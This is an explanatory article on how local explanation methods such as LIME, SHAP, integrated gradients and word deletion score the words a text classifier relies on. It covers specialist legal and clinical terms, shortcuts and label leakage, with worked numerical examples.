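# Domain-specific terms in text classification: what local explanations show about the words a classifier relies on

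## Why it matters which words a classifier relies on

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, usually with a probability for each. Researchers have built classifiers to predict which statute applies to a case, whether a patient will leave hospital the next day, and whether an online comment is toxic. A local explanation explains why a model gave its output for one particular text, usually by giving each word a score. In specialist fields, the highest scores often go to domain-specific terms, which are words or phrases much more common in one professional field than in general language. High scores for terms like "discharge" or "forgery" are not enough on their own to show that the classifier has learned the subject.

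A classifier can score well while relying on words unrelated to its classes, as an early and much-cited case shows. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, using messages from a standard collection of internet newsgroups. It correctly labelled 94% of the posts held back from training. They then explained single predictions with LIME, their method, which deletes words at random and records how the prediction shifts. Words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" ranked high, though they come from message headers and have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were labelled atheism. When the headers were removed, the classifier picked up the names of prolific posters such as "Keith" instead.

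To estimate how much the misleading features hurt accuracy on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages in each class and trained a second classifier on posts from which they had removed many of those features by hand. The original classifier scored 94.0% on newsgroup posts and 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy on the posts would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The second classifier's accuracy still fell by almost twenty points on the web pages, so the obvious header words explained only part of the problem.

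### From word counts to prompted language models

The simplest text classifiers count the words in a text and ignore their order, an approach called a bag of words. Many weight the counts by rarity, a scheme known as TF-IDF. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes a common version, which multiplies each word's count in the document by log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The document's vector of weighted counts is then scaled to a standard length. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them has a factor of 1, and a word found in nine has a factor of about 5.6. A rare technical term therefore enters the model with a larger value per occurrence than "the", whether or not it helps with the task.

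A linear classifier that uses single words as features has one weight per word and class, and anyone can read those weights directly. The newsgroup classifier also used single words but combined them nonlinearly, so it had no such weights to read.

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, read a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may read "discharge" as one token and an unfamiliar drug name as several. The network's representation of each token depends on the tokens around it, so a word has no fixed weight. Developers usually turn a transformer into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means further training a model already trained on a large body of text, this time on labelled examples. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a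 transformer on hospital notes to predict whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery.

A general language model can also classify text from a prompt, without labelled examples. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) gave a model the text of a statute and a summary of a case, and asked whether the statute applied and why. The model gives a fluent reason with its answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the reason matches what produced the answer.

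### What accuracy and word counts leave open

Held-out texts usually come from the same source as the training texts, so test accuracy can stay high even when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) showed in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* that even a rare cue can have this effect. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The planted names occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy averaged 77% on test reviews with their original names, which gave no sign that the model relied on the planted ones. When the names were replaced with that of the actor associated with the opposite label, accuracy fell from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones. When the planted names occurred in 1%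 of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the misleading name.

Counting words in the training data also does not show which words a classifier relies on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present (an odds ratio of 2.86), but a model trained on the data may or may not use this association. A stronger pattern, with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither of the two models they tested depended on it.

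### Faithful, plausible, or neither

A local explanation gives a word an attribution score, a positive or negative number that measures the word's contribution to the prediction. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it matches the reason a person would give. These properties are easy to confuse, and each is a matter of degree. For the newsgroup classifier, a list of words headed by "Posting" is implausible, but the sharp drop in accuracy on outside web pages suggests that it was largely faithful. A list headed by "God" and "church" would have seemed more plausible, but it probably would not have reflected what the classifier used.

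Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation that convinces people with one that reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing explanation that does not reflect that reasoning may then be the worst outcome. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the results of their indirect tests can vary across tasks and models.

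Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because people can supply the standard. A rationale is the passage a human expert marks as evidence for a label, such as the sentence in a film review that complains of a dull plot. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built from datasets with such markings, scores agreement with human rationales separately from faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that overlap with human highlights is a common measure of plausibility. A lawyer or doctor who reads a list of top-ranked words and finds it sensible is making the same comparison informally, and learns only about plausibility.

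A faithful explanation can show that a classifier made its decision on a bad basis. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not valid evidence for the task, as "Posting" was for atheism. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Leakage is information in the input that gives away the label and would not be available in real use. For example, some studies "predict" a court's verdict from the text of the judgment, which contains the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises this practice and reports that leakage affects hundreds of papers across scientific fields.

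### Four kinds of word that can rank high

Some words rank high because they belong to the definition of the label. An insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, and "dreadful" is part of what makes a review negative. Ravuru and Srivastava found sentiment words strongly associated with the labels in two sets of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. When they removed such words without changing the review's opinion, the predictions of a fine-tuned model barely changed. They tested only one model in one training run, but the result makes sense because sentiment words correlate with the label through the sentiment that the task measures, and a classifier that recognises the opinion does not need any particular word.

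Other words often appear with a label without being evidence for it. Ravuru and Srivastava searched a large set of online comments marked for toxicity for surface patterns that went with the labels and kept ten, six of which contained the names of demographic groups. A classifier that treats a group's name as an insult will flag harmless remarks about that group. An ordinarily trained classifier was 92.6% accurate on the comments overall, but only 59.0% accurate on the worst of the sixteen subsets the researchers made by dividing the comments by the group mentioned and by whether they were toxic.

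Stop words, which are very frequent words with little meaning for the task, can rank high when they appear more often in one class than another. The ten patterns in the toxicity data included the frequency of second-person pronouns. "You" is not hostile in itself, but people tend to address the person they are insulting, so the cue may not be pure noise. TF-IDF gives such words a low factor but does not remove them, so a steady difference in frequency between classes can still add up.

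The remaining kind are artefacts of how the dataset was built. "Posting" was in the newsgroup classifier's input because the collection included message headers. "Never" became a sign of contradiction in MNLI because of how crowd workers wrote contradicting sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was heavily correlated with the outcome. Such artefacts are often easy to spot once an explanation shows them, because no expert would give them as a reason.

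### Specialist terms do not fall into one kind

It is harder to judge whether a classifier should rely on a technical term. In one of the Indian criminal cases that Pawar and colleagues used, two bank officers were accused of having "dishonestly and fraudulently" inserted a clause into a minutes book. Section 471 of the Indian Penal Code punishes anyone who fraudulently or dishonestly uses a forged document as genuine, so the two adverbs are part of the definition of that label. They are regulatory terms, meaning domain-specific terms that state a legal duty or come from an official rule or criterion. Section 467 also deals with forgery, but only of particular documents such as wills and valuable securities, and it did not apply in this case. The word "forgery" is therefore associated with section 467 but is not enough to show that the section applies.

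The same dataset also contains specialist terms that reveal the answer. Pawar and colleagues found case descriptions that named the sections a model was supposed to predict, among them 498A and 324, whereas a description written before a court had considered the case would contain only facts. Masking section numbers alone proved difficult, so they replaced every number in the texts with a fixed character, which also removes dates and sums of money. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) similarly replaced party names in parliamentary speeches with a placeholder, because "I am speaking on behalf of" followed by the name would have made the speaker's politics trivial to guess.

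However, a label's name can appear in the text without being leakage. In a set of medical reports, *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) found the name of the specialty in 62.5% of autopsy reports and 29.5% of surgical ones. The paper calls this label leakage, but new autopsy reports will presumably still contain the word "autopsy". If the task is to sort finished reports, the word is legitimate evidence, unlike a section number that a court adds later.

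Hospital discharge is a harder case. Cho and colleagues studied 1,956 operations, and in 438 cases the patient went home the next day. "Discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and phrases about imminent release had some of the highest attribution scores, although the researchers had already filtered the notes by date. Notes from the day of surgery often contain phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the model could repeat the clinicians' forecast without assessing the patient. The filtering may have made such phrases more predictive. The researchers kept notes from the day before discharge for patients who left the day after surgery, but dropped notes from the day before discharge onwards for everyone else. Mentions of going home tomorrow would therefore remain mainly in the first group. However, a plan recorded on the day of surgery is real clinical information, and a hospital running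 the model that evening would have it. Cho and colleagues accept that some of these words reflect legitimate planning and that their method does not distinguish them from words that merely give away the outcome.

Whether a classifier should rely on a word can depend on the sentence it appears in. In a companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) masked "tomorrow" only when it appeared with words such as "discharge", "dc" or "go home". They left it unmasked elsewhere, treating it as a neutral reference to time.

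The uncertainty remains even after expert review. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) searched UK Employment Tribunal decisions for three-word phrases that reveal who won. The phrase "respondents failed to" is ordinary legal prose, but it also hints at the result. A law professor and a doctoral candidate in law independently judged whether each of 30 such phrases gave the outcome away, without seeing the outcomes or the model's weights. They agreed on 73% of the phrases.

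## How local explanation methods score words

The question of whether "discharge" or "dishonestly" is proper evidence usually arises because an explanation method has ranked the word near the top of a list. Methods compute their scores differently, so one classifier and one text can yield several rankings. A three-word text is enough to show this. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that "operators shall notify" is regulatory. It starts from 0.10 with no words present, adds 0.10 for "operators" and 0.35 for "notify", and adds a further 0.40 if "shall" and "notify" are both present:

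f = 0.10 + 0.10·o + 0.35·n + 0.40·s·n

Here o, s and n are 1 if "operators", "shall" and "notify" are present and 0 if they are not. The last term is an interaction, since "shall" has no effect without "notify". The classifier therefore gives these probabilities:

| Words present | Probability of "regulatory" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| shall | 0.10 |
| operators | 0.20 |
| operators, shall | 0.20 |
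| notify | 0.45 |
| operators, notify | 0.55 |
| shall, notify | 0.85 |
| operators, shall, notify | 0.95 |

The words together raise the probability by 0.85. The difficulty is how to divide the 0.40 that belongs to a pair.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the drop. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, call this leave-one-out score counterfactual, because it compares the text with a version in which the word is absent:

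score(w) = f(text) − f(text without w)

Deletion gives "operators" a score of 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10, "shall" 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 and "notify" 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. These scores add up to 1.25, although the three words together raise the probability by only 0.85. Removing either "shall" or "notify" also removes the 0.40 that comes from their interaction, so deletion counts that 0.40 twice.

Redundant words cause the opposite problem. If a classifier needs either "shall" or "must" and the text contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, attribute such results to deletion measuring a word's contribution only when every other word is present. However, the method takes little computation, needing 201 runs of the classifier for a text of 200 words.

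Scores also depend on which output the method explains. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same three deletions give 1.21, 2.74 and 4.33. "Notify" then scores 3.6 times as much as "operators", compared with 7.5 times on the probability scale.

### LIME: a straight line fitted to damaged copies

LIME, which exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", deletes many words at once. Mardaoui and Garreau describe how the default version for text works. If a text has d distinct words, LIME draws a number s from 1 to d, with every number equally likely, and removes s of those words at random. It removes every occurrence of a chosen word, so a "shall" that appears ten times gets a single score. By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of the text this way and runs the classifier on each. It stores each copy as a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which words remain.

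Copies closer to the original count for more. A copy with s words removed has the weight

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. In the three-word text, a copy that lacks one word has a weight of 0.76, a copy that lacks two has 0.24, and an empty copy has about 0.0003. LIME then fits a linear model to the results. It chooses an intercept b₀ and a score bⱼ for each word to minimise

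Σ over copies of weight × (f(copy) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzⱼ)²

where zⱼ is 1 if word j is in the copy. To keep the list readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K words in an explanation. They select the K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the scores for those words. A word can therefore be missing from a LIME list because K was small.

The fit is easiest to follow if all eight masks count equally. The effects of "operators" and of "notify" alone are linear, so the fit recovers them exactly. The interaction s·n is not linear, so the fit replaces it with its best linear approximation, s/2 + n/2 − 1/4. The scores are therefore 0.10 for "operators", 0.20 for "shall" and 0.55 for "notify", with an intercept of 0. The fitted line predicts 0.85 for the full text, while the classifier gives 0.95.

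LIME's own sampling and default weights give different scores of about 0.03, 0.23 and 0.58. "Operators" loses most of its score, although it adds exactly 0.10 whatever other words are present. This happens because the copies that lack one word carry most of the weight, and only the one without "operators" keeps both "shall" and "notify". The absence of "operators" therefore coincides with the interaction. The distortion is large here because the text is short. Mardaoui and Garreau show that when the bandwidth is large, the scores of words outside an interaction shrink in proportion to 1/d.

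### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In text classification, the players are words and the payoff is the change in prediction. If the words are added to an empty text one by one, each is credited with the change it causes. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The three words can be added in six orders. "Operators" adds 0.10 in all of them. "Shall" adds 0.40 in the three orders where it comes after "notify" and nothing in the others, so its average is 0.20. "Notify" adds 0.75 if "shall" is already present and 0.35 if it is not, so its average is 0.55. The scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55 add up to 0.85, the full change from the empty text.

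The same average can be written as a sum over subsets. If a text has M words and v(S) is the prediction when only the words in S are present, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They consider every explanation that consists of a starting value plus one score per word, a form that includes LIME's, and state three properties that the scores should have:

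- Local accuracy: the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present, its score does not fall.

Once v is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's weights are heuristic and do not in general produce these values. In the example, LIME's own sampling and weights gave 0.03, 0.23 and 0.58.

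Exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of words, which means more than a million for a text of 20. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP reduces the cost by using LIME's regression with different weights. A mask that keeps k of the M words has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the line must pass through both predictions. In the example the other six masks have equal weights of 1/3, and the constrained fit returns exactly 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55. For longer texts Kernel SHAP samples the masks, and the result is an estimate.

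The formula does not define what it means for a word to be "absent". The example deletes words. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction given the features in S, and in practice usually approximate it by treating the features as independent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing absent features with a fixed reference, replacing them with values from background data, and averaging over data that match the features present. The last two are equivalent only if the features are independent. Legal words such as "shall" and "notify" are not independent, so two sets of SHAP values for one sentence can differ even when both are computed correctly.

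### Why phrases lose to single words

Legal drafting relies on fixed phrases, which scores for single words represent badly. Suppose a classifier has learned that "replaced by the following" marks an amendment, and adds c to the probability only when all four words are present. Deleting any one of them removes the whole effect, so deletion gives each word c and counts the effect four times. Shapley values average over the orders in which the words can be added. Only the last of the four changes the probability, and each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets c/4. A linear fit with equally weighted masks gives each word c/8, the difference between the average probability with the word present and with it absent. When the word is present, the other three are also present in one mask out of eight, and when it is absent, the phrase is never complete. Game theorists call this score the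 Banzhaf value.

LIME randomly draws the number of words to delete before choosing which ones, so it produces copies with few deletions much more often than it would by tossing a coin for each word, and more phrases survive intact. For a long text with all copies weighted equally, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that each word of a p-word phrase scores about 6c/((p + 1)(p + 2)), or c/5 for a four-word phrase. By default, LIME also gives more weight to copies with fewer deletions, which raises the four-word score to about 0.3c.

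| Words in the phrase | Deletion | Shapley | LIME sampling, equal weights | All masks equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | c | 0.50c | 0.50c | 0.50c |
| 4 | c | 0.25c | 0.20c | 0.125c |
| 10 | c | 0.10c | 0.05c | 0.002c |

All the averaging methods give the same scores for pairs of words, which is why the linear fit and the Shapley values matched for "shall" and "notify". The methods' scores diverge quickly as phrases get longer.

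This dilution can reverse a ranking. Suppose c is 0.60 and the text also contains a word that adds 0.20 by itself. Each word of the phrase has a Shapley value of 0.15, so the single word ranks first even though the phrase changes the probability three times as much. "By" and "the" also score as high as "replaced". A stop word that ranks high may therefore be part of a phrase the classifier uses rather than noise.

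Treating the phrase as one unit solves the problem because every method then gives it a score of c, but someone has to know the phrase in advance. Sarpong and Commey also describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which scores groups of features directly. However, the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. A text of 200 different words contains 19,900 pairs and almost 65 million groups of four.

### What LIME does with rare words

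Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME returns for classifiers that use TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted by rarity. If word j occurs mⱼ times and has the rarity factor vⱼ, its feature is

φⱼ = mⱼvⱼ / √(Σₖ mₖ²vₖ²)

Dividing by the denominator scales the document's vector to length 1. When LIME removes words, the denominator shrinks, so the feature values of all remaining words grow.

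They first show that LIME's scores settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. This guarantee is weak in practice because the number of copies it requires grows with d⁹ and with e^(10/ν²), and the second factor is e¹⁶⁰ at the default bandwidth. In experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, however, the scores from 100 runs with 5,000 copies each closely matched the predicted values. There is no principled way to set the bandwidth, and in one example changing it reversed the sign of a word's score.

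With the fixed values, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, which makes simple models easy to analyse. If a model outputs 1 when a given word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word 1 and every other word 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also studied a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". The rule's output is 1 if "food" is present, plus 1 if the other two words are both present, minus 1 if all three are present. With equal weights and a long text, the phrase formula gives the highest value, about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, to "food", which can trigger the rule alone, and about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to each of the other two words.

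For a linear model with coefficient λⱼ for word j, the result is especially simple:

LIME score of word j ≈ 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

The constant exceeds 1 because of the scaling. A word that remains in a damaged copy has a larger feature value there than in the original text, so its presence appears to matter more. The approximation assumes a large bandwidth, many distinct words and no single word that dominates the document's vector. The last assumption is doubtful for a short text with one very rare term, such as a sentence that names an unusual drug.

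Under this formula, a specialist term can score high because its coefficient is large or because the term is rare. Suppose a technical term with a rarity factor of 5.6 and "shall", with a factor of 1.7, each occur once in a text. If the classifier has learned coefficients of 0.5 for the technical term and 1.5 for "shall", the products before scaling are 2.8 and 2.55, so the technical term ranks first with a third of the coefficient. LIME reports this correctly, because the classifier's sum includes the larger feature value. But the ranking does not show that the classifier learned a stronger association for the technical term. Only the coefficients can show that. Rarity alone is not enough for a high score, since a word with a coefficient of zero scores about zero however rare it is.

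Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is λⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), where λⱼ is the feature's weight, xⱼ is its value in this text and E[xⱼ] is its average value. A rare term has an average close to zero, so its score is close to λⱼxⱼ. The value of "the" is close to its average in most documents, so its score is much smaller than λⱼxⱼ. Specialist terms therefore score higher relative to common words under SHAP than under LIME for the same linear classifier.

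### Gradients and the choice of baseline

A transformer converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The model's output changes smoothly with these numbers, and the gradient is the rate of change. Anyone with access to the network can compute the gradient for every token in one backward pass, which takes much less computation than rerunning the network for thousands of deletions.

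The gradient at the input text can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero even though the input caused the entire rise. When a classifier is already almost certain, its output can be flat in the same way.

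Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that represents missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, o, s and n rise together from 0 to 1. At a point α along this line, the gradient is 0.10 for "operators", 0.40α for "shall" and 0.35 + 0.40α for "notify". The averages along the line are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55, the same as the Shapley values. The gradients at the end of the line are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.75, the same as the deletion scores. For the four-word phrase, integrated gradients also gives each word c/4.

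This agreement depends on the form of the classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values assign half to each input. They regard preferring one answer over the other as somewhat subjective.

Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, so analysts can check the approximation by comparing the total score with this difference. With 20 steps in the example, "shall" gets 0.21 and "notify" 0.56, and all the scores add up to 0.87 instead of 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise using more steps if it is further off.

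Choosing the baseline takes more thought than choosing the number of steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. No real text has such embeddings, but they argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero, so zero is a natural way to represent a word with no importance. They also advise checking that the classifier's output at the baseline is close to zero. They used this baseline to explain a model that sorts questions by the type of answer required. "How many" scored highly for numerical answers, as expected, but "charles" scored highly for yes/no answers, which exposed an accidental correlation.

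A different baseline gives different scores because it changes what the sentence is compared with. Suppose the baseline is "operators may notify", and the classifier treats "may" as if it were absent. The baseline probability is 0.55, and only one word differs between the baseline and the sentence, so "shall" receives the full 0.40 and "operators" and "notify" receive nothing. This comparison is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what turns a permission into a duty, but it would mislead someone who wants to know why the sentence is regulatory at all, because the most influential word gets a score of zero.

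Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe, avoids reliance on one baseline by averaging over many drawn from the data:

EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

If half the baselines are empty and half are "operators may notify", each word's score is the average of its two earlier scores: 0.05 for "operators", 0.30 for "shall" and 0.275 for "notify". These add up to 0.625, the difference between 0.95 and the average baseline probability. "Shall" now ranks first, so the choice of background texts can determine which word scores highest. A baseline drawn from real documents lines up with the input position by position, so the method may compare "shall" with whatever word is second in another document.

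### From word pieces to words

Gradient methods give a score to every number in every embedding, but readers want one score per word. The usual procedure adds the scores within each embedding to get a token score, then adds the token scores within each word. Addition suits complete methods because it preserves the total of the scores. If a model reads "notify" as "not" and "ify", with scores of 0.15 and 0.40, the word scores 0.55. An average would give 0.275 and understate the scores of words with more pieces. Adding absolute values would change the total whenever pieces have opposite signs.

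For methods based on deletion, it is safer to remove whole words. Removing only "ify" leaves "operators shall not", which has a different meaning.

Splitting a word into pieces can change its score even when the piece scores are added correctly. Suppose the classifier responds to "notify" only when both of its pieces are present. If each piece is a separate player, the 0.40 interaction with "shall" is split equally among three players, and "notify" gets two of the three shares of 0.133. The Shapley values become 0.10 for "operators", 0.13 for "shall" and 0.62 for "notify", compared with 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55 when each word is one player. Integrated gradients scores change in the same way if the pieces combine by multiplication. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, so scoring pieces can favour a specialist term over an ordinary word that interacts with it. For Shapley values and LIME, analysts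 can prevent this by using whole words as the units from the start.

### The smallest set of words that changes the class

Scores do not show which words were necessary for the classifier's decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost therefore define an explanation as a set of words in the document such that removing all of them changes the predicted class but removing only some does not.

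With a threshold of 0.5, removing "notify" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.20 and changes the class. Removing only "shall" leaves it at 0.55 and removing only "operators" leaves it at 0.85, so neither word is an explanation alone. Removing both lowers it to 0.45, which changes the class. The text therefore has two explanations, "notify" and the pair "operators" and "shall". Both are minimal, because every word in them is needed to change the class, but "notify" is the smallest. At a threshold of 0.4, the pair would not be an explanation.

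Testing every combination is impossible for long documents, so Martens and Provost wrote a search algorithm called SEDC. It starts by removing each word on its own. It then takes the combination that lowered the score most without changing the class, and tries removing each remaining word along with it. It skips any combination that contains an explanation already found. In the example, it finds the explanation "notify", expands "shall", skips "shall" with "notify", and finds the explanation "shall" with "operators".

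For a linear two-class model, the first explanation SEDC finds is guaranteed to be as small as possible. This isn't guaranteed for other models, which may need a further check to remove superfluous words. When Martens and Provost searched more thoroughly for smaller sets of words, they shortened fewer than 1% of explanations, by one word each, and the search took up to two hours per explanation.

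The approach was tested on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, using a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Explanations often contained about a dozen words. The classifier no longer labeled one page as adult when "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" were removed. "Welcome" is probably on the list because it appears in the notices that ask visitors to such sites to confirm their age.

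The method suits a class that requires positive evidence, such as "adult" or "regulatory". It rarely explains why a text is not regulatory, because the text may contain no regulatory pattern, and removing words cannot add one. Phrases also produce odd results. If a text passes the threshold only because it contains "replaced by the following", removing any word of that phrase changes the class, so "the" alone counts as a complete explanation.

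### When the classifier is a prompted language model

Several of these methods need information that a prompted language model may not provide. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that companies often offer models only through an online interface, so users have no access to gradients and may see only a yes or a no. Methods based on deletion still work, but by default SHAP needs 500 extra calls to the model for each explanation and LIME needs 5,000.

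Using a yes-or-no output instead of a probability also loses information. Suppose the example classifier outputs only whether the probability is at least 0.5. The output is then yes when "notify" is present with at least one other word. Deletion gives "notify" a score of 1 and the other two words scores of 0. The Shapley values are 2/3 for "notify" and 1/6 each for "operators" and "shall", although "shall" had twice the score of "operators" on the probability scale.

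If the model does give probabilities, the analyst must choose whether to explain the probability it states in words or the one its software reports for the token "yes". *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the two differ. The analyst must also decide which parts of the prompt to remove. The instructions also affect the answer, so scores for the document's words are comparable only if the instructions stay fixed. An empty document is still a valid input, and Naudot and colleagues use the model's response to an empty input as the starting value.

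Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. Naudot and colleagues show that this breaks the rule that Shapley values add up to the total change. The full sum adds and subtracts the prediction for each intermediate subset with equal total weight, so these predictions should cancel. If the software queries the model again each time, "operators notify" might score 0.55 wherever it is added and 0.60 where it is subtracted. Its weight on each side is one third, so the total would be off by about 0.017. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the rule, but it does not remove the randomness, because a second analysis would store different answers.

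To reduce the number of calls to the classifier, Naudot and colleagues also compute Shapley values within a window that slides along the text, keeping all words outside the window. A window of one word is the same as deletion, and a window as long as the text gives ordinary Shapley values. In the example, a window of two words gives "operators" 0.10, "shall" 0.30 and "notify" 0.55. The score for "shall" falls between its deletion score and its Shapley value, and the three scores add up to 0.95 instead of 0.85. The method also handles interactions between distant words as deletion does, because those words never share a window. This matters in legal sentences, where a long clause can separate "shall" from its verb.

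Other methods reduce the number of units or subsets. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) describes earlier work that divides a fixed prompt template into segments, and TokenSHAP, which estimates token scores from random samples. The paper computes SHAP scores for language models that predict outcomes from financial tables. It also prompts the model to say whether a feature will have a positive, neutral or negative impact. This takes only one call, but the answer is more generated text and does not measure what changes the prediction.

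Rawal and colleagues avoid extra calls altogether. Their method, Rule of Thumb, collects the answers a model has already given for a set of documents and trains a simple additive model to predict them:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ over j in J of fⱼ(xⱼ) + G )

C(x) is the language model's answer, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score of feature j, G is a general starting value, and F converts the sum into a probability. During training, the method hides random features so that the sum gives a reasonable estimate from any subset J. Unlike SHAP or LIME scores, the resulting scores show how much knowing a word helps to predict the model's answer, not what would happen if the word were removed. If "pursuant" always appears alongside "shall", "pursuant" can score highly even if the language model does not use it.

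Rawal and colleagues compared the methods on a transformer fine-tuned to predict the outcome of court appeals. They had access to the network and could run all of the methods. People had marked the important passages in the judgments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with those markings, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65, LIME 0.62 and random scores 0.47. These figures measure plausibility, so they do not show which method best reflects what the classifier used.

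## From single explanations to the vocabulary of a class

A local explanation covers one text. If "unemployed" scores high in one speech, the classifier may respond to the word everywhere or only together with other words in that speech. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter greatly for one prediction and hardly at all for the model in general. To find which words a classifier generally relies on, analysts therefore combine many explanations into a class-level summary, a ranking of words for a whole class. Many software tools do this by averaging the absolute scores of each feature over the training data. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues call such averages makeshift because local methods were not designed to give a global view of a model.

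### Sums favour "the", averages favour rare words

Suppose an analyst explains 1,000 political speeches with LIME and keeps the ten highest-scoring words in each. Three words turn out as follows:

| Word | Speeches containing it | Speeches with it in the top ten | Score each time | Sum of scores | Sum divided by speeches containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 300 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 0.006 |
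| unemployed | 40 | 30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.075 |
| privatisation | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.120 |

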